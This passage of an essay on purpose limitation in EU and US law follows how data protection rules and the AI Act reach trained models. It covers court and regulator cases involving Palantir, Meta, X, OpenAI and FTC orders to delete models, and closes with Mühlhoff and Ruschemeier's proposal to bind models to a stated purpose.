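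In the Mainz case, an explicit statutory purpose gave less protection than it appeared to, and the prosecution service was judging its own conduct. The prosecutors called the case a lawful change of purpose, but their view alone does not establish that it was one. Even so, the case was not a clear success for enforcement.

The EU expanded the use of Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in a more orderly way. Eurodac opened in 2003 to help governments work out which country was responsible for an asylum application. A 2013 regulation allowed police forces and Europol to search it from 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. They had to check certain other databases first and have good reason to think the search would help. Before the regulation was adopted, the EDPS objected that the Commission had not shown the change was necessary. A 2024 regulation,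 which has applied since June 2026, added facial images and lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting from fourteen to six.

Legislators changed the purpose of an asylum database so that police could use it, and no agency had to break the law. They debated the change in public and attached conditions, which is much better than a secret arrangement between a prosecutor and a health office. But the people whose fingerprints were in the database had been obliged to provide them and could not vote for those legislators.

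A constitutional court can limit how legislators use this power. In 2018, the German state of Hesse gave its police a legal basis for running big data analysis software, according to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. The civil liberties group challenged that law and a similar one in Hamburg. The software, supplied by the American company Palantir, let officers search across databases that the police had previously kept separate. These held information about witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

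In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the states of Hesse and Hamburg (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). Besides the change in each record's purpose, the court considered that combining records can reveal things about a person that no single file contains. It therefore treated the analysis as an intrusion in its own right, even though the police had collected no new data. The court found that the laws allowed such analysis too readily. The more data the police want to combine, and the more open-ended their methods, the more serious and specific the danger must be to justify the analysis.

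This reasoning is useful for thinking about AI because it limits the analysis itself, so police cannot justify a new tool just by showing that they obtained each record lawfully. But the court didn't ban such software. It voided Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to amend its own, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023). Hesse rewrote its law that summer. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would draft a legal basis for a new analysis system there, Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported. The judgment made the states define more carefully when police could use the software, and police continued to use it.

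### User posts as training data

When a social media company trains an AI model on its users' posts, the change of purpose is fairly clear. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 was sharing them with other people and could hardly have expected them to help train a model. But this use is less threatening than the telephone company's credit model, because it doesn't normally lead to decisions about individual users.

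In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on European users' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but paused at the Irish regulator's request. It announced a revised plan in April 2025, under which adults could object before training began on 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the plan, but the court refused on 23 May. After the brief examination usual in urgent proceedings, it accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, given the measures it had taken to reduce the effect on users, including letting them object.

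Two days earlier, the Irish regulator had announced that it would let Meta proceed while monitoring the results. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had started urgent proceedings of his own and then dropped them. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's application against the same training because the matter was no longer urgent. None of these decisions conclusively settled whether the training was lawful, but they allowed it to go ahead. Removing posts from a model after training is much harder than keeping them out.

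X, formerly Twitter, had less success. In July 2024 its users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that let the company use their posts to train its chatbot, Grok. In August the Irish regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order. Within days X promised to stop using public posts that it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the promise permanent. The regulator then ended the court case but opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025.

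The two companies' preparations probably explain much of the difference. Meta gave notice, offered a way to object and spent months negotiating with the regulator, whereas X began without first telling its users. The regulator was therefore enforcing something closer to fair warning than to purpose limitation. So far, a company that announces a new purpose early enough and lets people opt out has had a good chance of being allowed to pursue it.

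### What the successful cases have in common

Purpose limitation worked best when a regulator or court could compare a written document with a legal standard. The EDPS found that the purposes were missing from the Commission's contract, and the German judges found that the conditions in the Hessian police law were too loose. Neither had to show that anyone had misused a particular record. When the Hungarian authority instead argued that Digi's actual use of data was incompatible with its original purpose, it lost on that point.

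Misuse that leaves no public document is harder to catch, and outsiders often discover it by luck. An ethical hacker found Digi's forgotten database, and journalists exposed the Luca case. The Dutch blacklist ran for more than six years. People who are refused a benefit because they are on a secret list can't complain about the list, because they don't know it exists.

It also helped when the organisation could not approve its own new purpose. The Commission had to satisfy the EDPS, and Hesse had to satisfy the Constitutional Court. In Mainz, by contrast, the prosecutors' superiors decided that the prosecutors had acted lawfully, and in Singapore the government wrote the replacement for its own promise.

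Finally, the remedy has to come while the organisation can still change what it is doing. The Irish regulator obtained X's promise within weeks because it sought an urgent court order before completing an investigation. It took six years to reach a decision on LinkedIn, and a company that trains a new model every few months could replace its models many times in that period.

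## When data protection law reaches a trained model

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and has no rules specifically for AI models. It applies when a developer trains a model on personal data and when someone runs the model on personal data. While the weights are merely being stored or transferred between companies, it applies only if the weights themselves contain personal data.

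If a model's weights contain personal data, selling the model means disclosing that data, so the sale must be compatible with the purpose for which the seller collected it. If the weights contain no personal data, the sale discloses none, and purpose limitation stopped applying when training finished.

### When a model counts as personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models, which learn from text to produce text, store no personal data, because training breaks the text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. In September the Irish regulator asked for a common position from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together and replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018. In December the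 EDPB concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data may be anonymous, but regulators should not assume that it is. The opinion guides regulators, but a court could still take a different view.

A model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it is an easy case, because it contains personal data by design. Most developers have no such aim, but their models can still memorise parts of the training data, and the EDPB cites research in which people extracted personal data from models. Users sometimes obtain such data by accident.

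The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the weights and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". A regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information an attacker might have.

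The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. It can show how it chose and filtered its sources, or that it used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record affects the model. It can also report the results of testing the model against attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That would be revealing if all the records came from an addiction clinic. The EDPB warns that resistance to known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. If the documentation doesn't support the claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has shown that the model leaks personal data.

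Redeploying a model can change whether it counts as anonymous. The EDPB accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that strangers can attack in unknown ways. So a hospital's model might be anonymous while only its staff can query it, but stop being so when the hospital publishes the weights. But the test covers only leaks of the training data, so a model that leaks nothing remains anonymous even if its new use harms other people.

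Large chatbots fail this test if it is read literally. When a chatbot correctly answers a question about where a politician went to school, it has probably disclosed personal data from its training. A specialised model that returns a single score is much easier to make anonymous. The models most likely to fall outside the GDPR therefore include those that sort and score people, even though they often have a definite purpose that a regulator could enforce.

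### What unlawful training means for later use

The EDPB also considered what should happen to a model if its developer trained it without a legal basis. It left the compatibility test out of its analysis, noting only that the test may be relevant and that regulators should assess it. But it said regulators should expect some detail about a model's purpose during development, which may include whether the developer intends to sell the model.

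Suppose first that the weights contain personal data and the same developer goes on to use them. A regulator can issue an order against the original training, and that order will normally affect the later use too, because a developer told to delete someone's data can't keep processing it inside the model. Without such an order, whether the earlier breach affects the later use depends on the case. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests to run the model, the breach counts against it when a regulator weighs those interests.

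A company that acquires such a model from someone else is responsible for its own processing. The EDPB expects it to check appropriately how the developer trained the model, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The riskier the planned use, the more thorough the check should be. This gives buyers a reason to question developers about training, but they may not learn much. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, and a search for past rulings won't reveal a breach that nobody has investigated.

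If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, however, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation and that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The GDPR would still cover any personal data that users later enter.

There is a case for this, because the people in the training data are no longer exposed and developers have a reason to remove personal data properly. It still looks like a way to escape the consequences of a breach, although a regulator can act against the developer over the training itself. The EDPB's list of possible measures includes fines and, where proportionate, an order to erase the whole model. But a buyer who already holds an anonymous copy is not processing anyone's personal data by keeping it, so it is hard to see what a data protection regulator could order the buyer to do.

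### Data that are personal for one holder only

In September 2025 the Court of Justice added a complication in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several respondents complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

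The CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". They can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) adds that the comments would still have been personal data for Deloitte if it could have identified their authors by cross-checking them with other information. The SRB's duty to tell people about the recipient arose when the SRB collected the comments, so that duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these are closely modelled on the GDPR, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a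 transfer of pseudonymised data* points out.

The judgment was not about AI models, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. A developer that has kept its training data might be able to match a fragment of a model's output to a named patient, while a buyer who has only the weights could not. If a court followed the same reasoning, the weights would be personal data for the developer but not for the buyer. The buyer could then hold the model without complying with the GDPR, and would have no GDPR duty to check how the developer had trained it. The developer would still have to tell the patients who was receiving their data, so they might learn about the sale but have no claim against the buyer.

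This argument has limits. A buyer doesn't need a key to identify people if the model produces their full names and addresses, and a buyer that later obtains the means to identify people would be subject to the GDPR again.

### Orders to delete a model

The best-known orders to destroy models come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

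In 2017, Everalbum added a feature to its photo storage app, Ever, that used facial recognition to organise users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum switched the feature on for most users without letting them turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. Under a settlement proposed in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which described the settlement as apparently the first of its kind, quotes a definition covering any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Everalbum therefore couldn't keep a model by showing that most of its training data came from elsewhere.

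Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. He acknowledged that the FTC had let earlier offenders keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* gives the example of Google and YouTube, which kept their algorithms when they settled a case about children's data.

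Two later orders extended the remedy. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled allegations that their weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system for spotting suspected shoplifters had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

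The Rite Aid order comes closest to controlling how a company uses a model, because the FTC mainly complained about what happened to people in the shops. The Everalbum and Kurbo cases were about how the companies had obtained or kept their data, so a company that had collected the same data properly could have kept its models.

American regulators now seem less keen on ordering deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) describe the remedy as common under former FTC chair Lina Khan, but report that in March 2026 commissioner Mark Meador said such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that no option had been ruled out. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas that required neither deletion nor payment.

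That case involved about three million user photos that OkCupid gave to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the transfer breached OkCupid's own privacy policy, though the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. This was a good result, but it came nearly twelve years after the transfer, and the public has no evidence beyond Clarifai's statement that the models are gone.

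The FTC has also withdrawn an order about what an AI product may do. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC later reopened the case and set the order aside. The law firm expects the agency to demand evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a product unfair, particularly if the product also has lawful uses, as nearly every general-purpose model does.

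### The fine on OpenAI

Europe's most prominent attempt to penalise a developer over the training of a general-purpose model failed on jurisdiction. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, shortly after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data. It also objected to the company's privacy policy, its lack of age checks, and its failures to report the leak to the Garante and to carry out an earlier information campaign. It did not base the fine on purpose limitation.

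On 18 March the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's entire decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company whose main EU base is in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. But in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent Ireland the files on violations it considered to be continuing and kept the files on those it considered finished. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, and it did not consider whether the training was lawful.

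The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI, and notes that the fine did not survive. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, questions whether Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If it has none, a foreign developer could launch a product, wait to see who investigates, and open an EU office just before the first fine. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU base and faces about a dozen parallel investigations.

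That worry is most serious for one-off failures, such as not reporting a data breach. If OpenAI still runs a model that contains personal data, the Irish regulator can presumably examine that as ongoing conduct. But more than three years after the Italian ban, no court had decided in this case whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training.

### A lawful model sold for a harmful use

In all these cases, the developer had allegedly broken the law. Purpose limitation is harder to apply when the developer has complied with it.

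Suppose a chain of private clinics in the EU asks 5,000 patients for permission to record their consultations and train a model on the recordings. The model will use a minute of speech to estimate how likely the speaker is to be depressed. According to the consent form, doctors will use the model to help them decide whom to refer for treatment.

The GDPR covers this stage thoroughly. Purpose limitation applies to the recordings, and because the clinics rely on consent to process health data, that consent must be explicit. The clinics train the model with differential privacy and commission a range of attacks to test it. The regulator reviews the results and agrees that the model is anonymous, even if someone obtained the weights.

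Two years later the clinics sell the weights to a company that screens job applicants. No rule in the GDPR applies to this sale. It discloses no personal data, so it isn't further processing and the compatibility test doesn't apply. A patient who hears about the sale can withdraw her consent, but that doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, and the model contains none of her personal data to erase. *EDPS v SRB* doesn't help her either, since the weights aren't personal data even for the clinics. The regulator can't order the clinics to delete the model as a remedy for unlawful training, because the training was lawful.

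She might have a case if the clinics were already planning the sale when she agreed, because they would then have misled her about the purpose. An American company that sold such a model after promising never to do so might face a deception claim from the FTC. Both arguments depend on what the developer said or intended at the start, so neither works against a developer that was honest and later changed its mind.

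The GDPR applies again when the screening company runs an applicant's voice through the model. The recording is personal data, and an estimate of whether she is depressed is health data. The company needs a legal basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data. It could hardly rely on consent, since someone who wants a job is rarely free to refuse. It would also have to tell applicants what it was doing, and if it rejected them automatically, the limits on automated decisions would apply. This use would almost certainly be unlawful in the EU.

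So the law still restricts some uses of an anonymous model. But those restrictions leave a gap, even if the patients are no longer at risk and the applicants have rights of their own. The patients agreed to help people with depression get treatment, and their recordings now help employers avoid hiring such people. The applicants' rights are also harder to enforce than a limit on the sale would have been. Like the people on the Dutch blacklist, rejected applicants may never learn why, and a regulator would have to discover and investigate each buyer separately. Meanwhile, the clinics can go on selling copies.

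If the buyer is outside the EU and screens only people there, the GDPR won't normally apply to the screening either. European data protection law would then have governed the model only until the clinics finished training it. To hold the clinics to their original purpose when they sell the model, lawmakers would need a rule that applies to the model itself, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose.

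## Attaching a purpose to the model: the EU AI Act and the proposal to go further

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It applies whether or not a model contains personal data, so it covers some cases that data protection law doesn't. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. A system's risk depends largely on its purpose, so the Act's rules about purpose apply mainly to systems.

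### Who decides what a system is for

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. The provider states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

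A system's intended purpose largely determines which duties apply. A system is usually high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, life and health insurance, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions.

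Writing about a draft of the Act, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warned that a company could declare a harmless purpose to escape the high-risk rules. They argued that a supervisory authority, rather than the provider, should judge a system by its possible uses. The final text partly addresses this. Sales material counts towards the intended purpose, so a company that advertises a "conversation coach" to recruiters can't easily deny that it is for hiring. A provider may still argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The objection remains strong when a provider describes its product vaguely and lets customers decide how to use it.

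### When a new purpose brings new duties

Under the GDPR, a new purpose can be unlawful because it is too different from the old one. The AI Act makes no such comparison and usually lets an organisation adopt a new purpose, but the organisation then becomes responsible for it. Under Article 25, deployers take on the provider's obligations if they put their own brand on someone else's system, substantially modify it or repurpose it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

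Suppose a firm buys a writing assistant for its letters and later uses it to rank job applicants. If the assistant's provider never intended it for hiring, the firm has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider under the AI Act. The firm must then produce technical documentation for a model it did not build. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a good reason to exclude hiring in their terms, since doing so can spare them from handing over documents. A firm that ignores the exclusion still has a provider's duties but probably cannot fulfil them.

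Article 25 works well when a company builds a hiring product on someone else's system and sells it, because the product has a name, customers and advertisements that a regulator can find. The firm with the writing assistant is much harder to catch, because an employee has only pasted some CVs into a window. Deployers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but a firm that hasn't noticed it has become a provider is unlikely to do so.

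Article 25 also does not help the people whose data trained the model. Suppose the clinics in the earlier example sold the weights of their depression model, without an interface, to a company that screens applicants. The model is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, and without an interface it is not yet a system. If the buyer built a high-risk system with it, the clinics would have to agree in writing to supply technical information, but the Act would not require them to refuse the sale. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see this as a considerable gap in accountability.

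### What developers of general-purpose models must write down

Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The developer must also give information to companies that build on the model. Both sets of documents must cover the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, and the developer's acceptable use policy.

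This obliges the developer to disclose its policy, but the Act doesn't specify what the policy must forbid, and a customer who breaks the policy doesn't break the Act by doing so. A developer could truthfully list the model's tasks as "writing, summarising and coding", which would exclude very little. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide these documents unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this exemption treats the more dangerous models as the safer ones, because a model that anyone can download is the hardest to keep to a purpose.

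Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also take on its developer's duties, but only for the modification. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set the threshold for this at one third of the computation used to train the original model, measured against the computation used for the modification. A modifier that cannot find out the original figure may instead apply a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses a systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not.

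Few modifiers come close to the threshold. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million. If cost is a fair guide to computation, a $10,000 fine-tuning run would use around 0.2 per cent as much. The threshold also does not depend on purpose. A developer could spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a general-purpose model to assess insurance claims without becoming responsible for the model, and might achieve the same change with written instructions alone. Article 25 would still apply if the resulting system were high-risk, so the Act covers some changes of purpose at the level of the product.

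### Uses that the Act forbids outright

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, describe the bans in Article 5 as the only specific legal limits on the purposes for which people may create and use AI models. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
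- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile alone;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- deducing traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

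A 2026 amendment extended the restrictions to intimate deepfakes made without consent and to AI-generated child abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

These bans are the closest thing in the Act to fixed purpose limits. A provider can't escape them by rewriting its instructions, and national authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the bans cover only uses that legislators found unacceptable for everybody. They don't stop a model built for one acceptable purpose from being used for another.

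The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. According to an explanatory recital, the Act doesn't apply when an army or intelligence service takes a system sold to civilians and uses it for these purposes, even if the system is unmodified. The Act does apply if police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement. So a developer's documented purpose has no force under the Act when a system is redeployed for military or national security use, where many people would most want it to hold.

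### The high-risk rules now start in December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed this on the same day as the separate Digital Omnibus on data protection, which is still unfinished. Parliament passed the AI amendment on 16 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the final text was adopted on 29 June, according to the law firm Cooley. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and came into force three days later.

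| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the two new dates for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widened the AI Office's enforcement role. The firm that ranks applicants with its writing assistant does not take on a provider's duties until December 2027, because those duties don't apply to anyone before then.

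Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think it controls too little, but both sides can cite the delay in support. Cooley explains that the high-risk rules had to wait because key technical standards, which companies need to show that they comply, were not ready. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier had already criticised the Act for leaving central ethical questions, such as when human oversight makes sense, to the private bodies that set these standards and have little democratic legitimacy.

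### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, want to regulate what happens between training a model and applying it to someone. During that time, its holder can store, copy or sell the model, or merge it into something larger, and data protection law does not apply if the model is anonymous. They argue that the risk exists as soon as training ends. Whoever holds a model that predicts alcohol use from social media activity can apply it to anybody with an account, including people who never contributed any data. They consider this ability a form of power that the public should control before anyone uses it.

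Under the proposal, a developer would have to state a legitimate purpose before training a model. That purpose would have to be compatible with the one the training data was collected for, and the developer would have to document it and keep to it throughout the model's life. Anyone who later uses, modifies or republishes the model would be bound by the same limit. An authority under democratic control would decide which purposes are acceptable, rather than the developer or the people in the dataset.

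Under a paired rule for anonymised datasets, an organisation could train a model on a dataset only if it could prove the purpose for which the data was originally collected, and only if the model followed that purpose. Without this rule, a hospital that could not sell its model to an insurer could hand over the anonymised recordings instead, and the insurer could train its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite newspaper reports that UK Biobank, which holds health data donated by volunteers for medical research, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

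The duties would increase with the risk. Everyone who trained or reused a model would have to trace the purpose of the training data and assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the developer didn't intend. If the assessment identified a high-risk use, such as one listed in Annex III, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. The developer would then need the authority's permission before publishing the model's weights. The authority could require hosted access instead, so that the developer kept control over who used the model and for what.

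Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the rule three aims. The first is to hold both the organisation that builds a model and the one that reuses it accountable for the new use, however many times the model has changed hands. The second is to make supervision possible, since regulators can't currently find out which models exist and where they have gone. The third is to limit collective harm. The GDPR's rule mainly protects the people whose data was collected, while this one would protect the people the model might be used on, and would protect society more widely from discrimination that no single victim can prove.

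### A depression detector leaves the hospital

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example resembles the earlier one about the clinics, but it starts in a public university hospital, where psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their speech and anonymised medical records for research. The hospital then passes a depression detector trained on this data to an insurer, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline. In another version, the hospital passes the detector to a company that builds software for evaluating job interviews.

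The hiring scenario is plausible. Heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars, mentions in its introduction a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voice.

Under the proposed rule, the researchers would state before training that the model was for psychiatric diagnosis. Their assessment would show that employers and health insurers could also use it, so the researchers would have to register it. The hospital could share the model with another hospital for diagnosis. If it sold the model to the insurer, the hospital would break the rule by selling it and the insurer by using it. A regulator could act before the insurer turned anyone down.

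The hiring version is now a weaker argument for a new law than when they first made it. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans apply this to recruitment and give detecting depression at work as an example of a forbidden use. In the heise online interview, Mühlhoff doubted that the Act's rules on AI at work would be enough, and said that private companies need not assess the effect on fundamental rights. That is true of most private employers, but the Act does require the assessment from lenders and some insurers. The insurance version is still a good test, because pricing health insurance is a high-risk use, not a banned one. From December 2027, an insurer could use the detector if it met the Act's requirements and had a lawful basis for processing the callers' data.

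A ban on the final use is also easy to evade if nobody can tell what a product contains. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a model that predicts hepatitis B from social media data. A company could merge it into a larger model that outputs only whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. The software would never display or store a prediction about hepatitis, and a rejected applicant would have almost no way to prove that one had affected the decision. This is probably their best argument for controlling the transfer of models. A sale usually produces a contract and a payment that a regulator can inspect, but there may be little left to inspect once the buyer has merged the model into another product.

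### Can a general-purpose model have a purpose that binds?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose a developer might state. For the depression detector, this already excludes insurers and employers, but it leaves some room for argument. A clinic might use the detector to decide whom to refuse an expensive therapy, and an occupational health company might describe screening an employer's staff as care. "Helping psychiatrists decide whom to assess for depression" would be narrower, and the hospital could state it truthfully because it knew what it was building.

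The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state a purpose that is both accurate and restrictive. An accurate description would be too broad to exclude even the insurer, while a narrow one, such as drafting customer support replies, would restrict use but be false.

Tying the model to the purpose of its training data makes the problem worse. The hospital has one dataset, which patients supplied for one reason, but a large language model learns from much of the public web, where people posted for reasons as different as sharing a recipe and announcing a death. Almost no use would be allowed if the model's purpose had to be compatible with all of those purposes, and almost every use would be if compatibility with some were enough. The proposal doesn't explain how to combine the different purposes.

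Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that purposes stated by the provider don't work for general-purpose models. They propose that democratic bodies draw up a list of permitted purposes, actors and settings instead. General-purpose models with systemic risk would have to fit the list, and a model whose purpose is too open-ended to be binding could not be offered in that form.

This is consistent, but it would outlaw the leading chatbots as companies now sell them. A supporter could reply that nobody is entitled to a market for open-ended models. The loss would still be large, because ordinary people constantly find harmless uses that no committee would think to list, and each would be forbidden until someone added it.

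Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing health records, as a precedent. It permits purposes such as public health monitoring, statistics and teaching, and forbids others, including advertising and decisions to exclude people from insurance. The comparison works well for the hospital's detector but is less encouraging for general-purpose models, because the permitted purposes, Ruschemeier told heise online, are very broad even though the scheme covers only health data. Most of the scheme's limits on reuse seem to come from its prohibitions, and the same would probably be true of a list written for chatbots.

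Restricting who can have a model may be more practical than restricting what it is used for. An inspector can establish whether an insurer holds a copy of the depression detector much more easily than what the insurer does with it. But this approach also works best for specialised models. An insurer has no good reason to own a psychiatric detector, but it could use a general-purpose model for many legitimate tasks, such as handling correspondence.

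### Other objections

The legal scholar Hildebrandt agrees with the big-data critics that nobody can name the uses of a large dataset before analysing it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that a developer could state "basic research" as its purpose, explore freely, and need a new review only before putting the result to practical use. This seems reasonable for a university laboratory. But a general-purpose model would need a new review whenever someone found a new kind of application, so how well this works depends on how many reviews the authority can handle.

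Hahn, another scholar they discuss, uses contextual integrity to argue for enforcing the existing rule more strictly against companies with a lot of data. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that an anonymous model contains nobody's data, so there is no data subject whose expectations it could violate. That answer is hard to reconcile with their own argument in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that reusing such a model betrays the patients' trust, and that the law should extend people's reasonable expectations to models trained on their data. They could accept Hahn's point about the patients and still want a separate rule to protect everyone else.

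A harder question for the proposal is why the origin of the training data should matter if the aim is to prevent collective harm. An insurer might tell its customers that it was building a tool to price policies, record them, and train a depression detector on the recordings. The model's purpose would match the purpose of the data, but the next applicant with depression would be no better off than if the recordings had been collected for something else. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier can reply that the purpose must also be legitimate and that the authority would reject this one. In that case the authority's judgement prevents the harm, and comparing the model's purpose with that of the data does not help.

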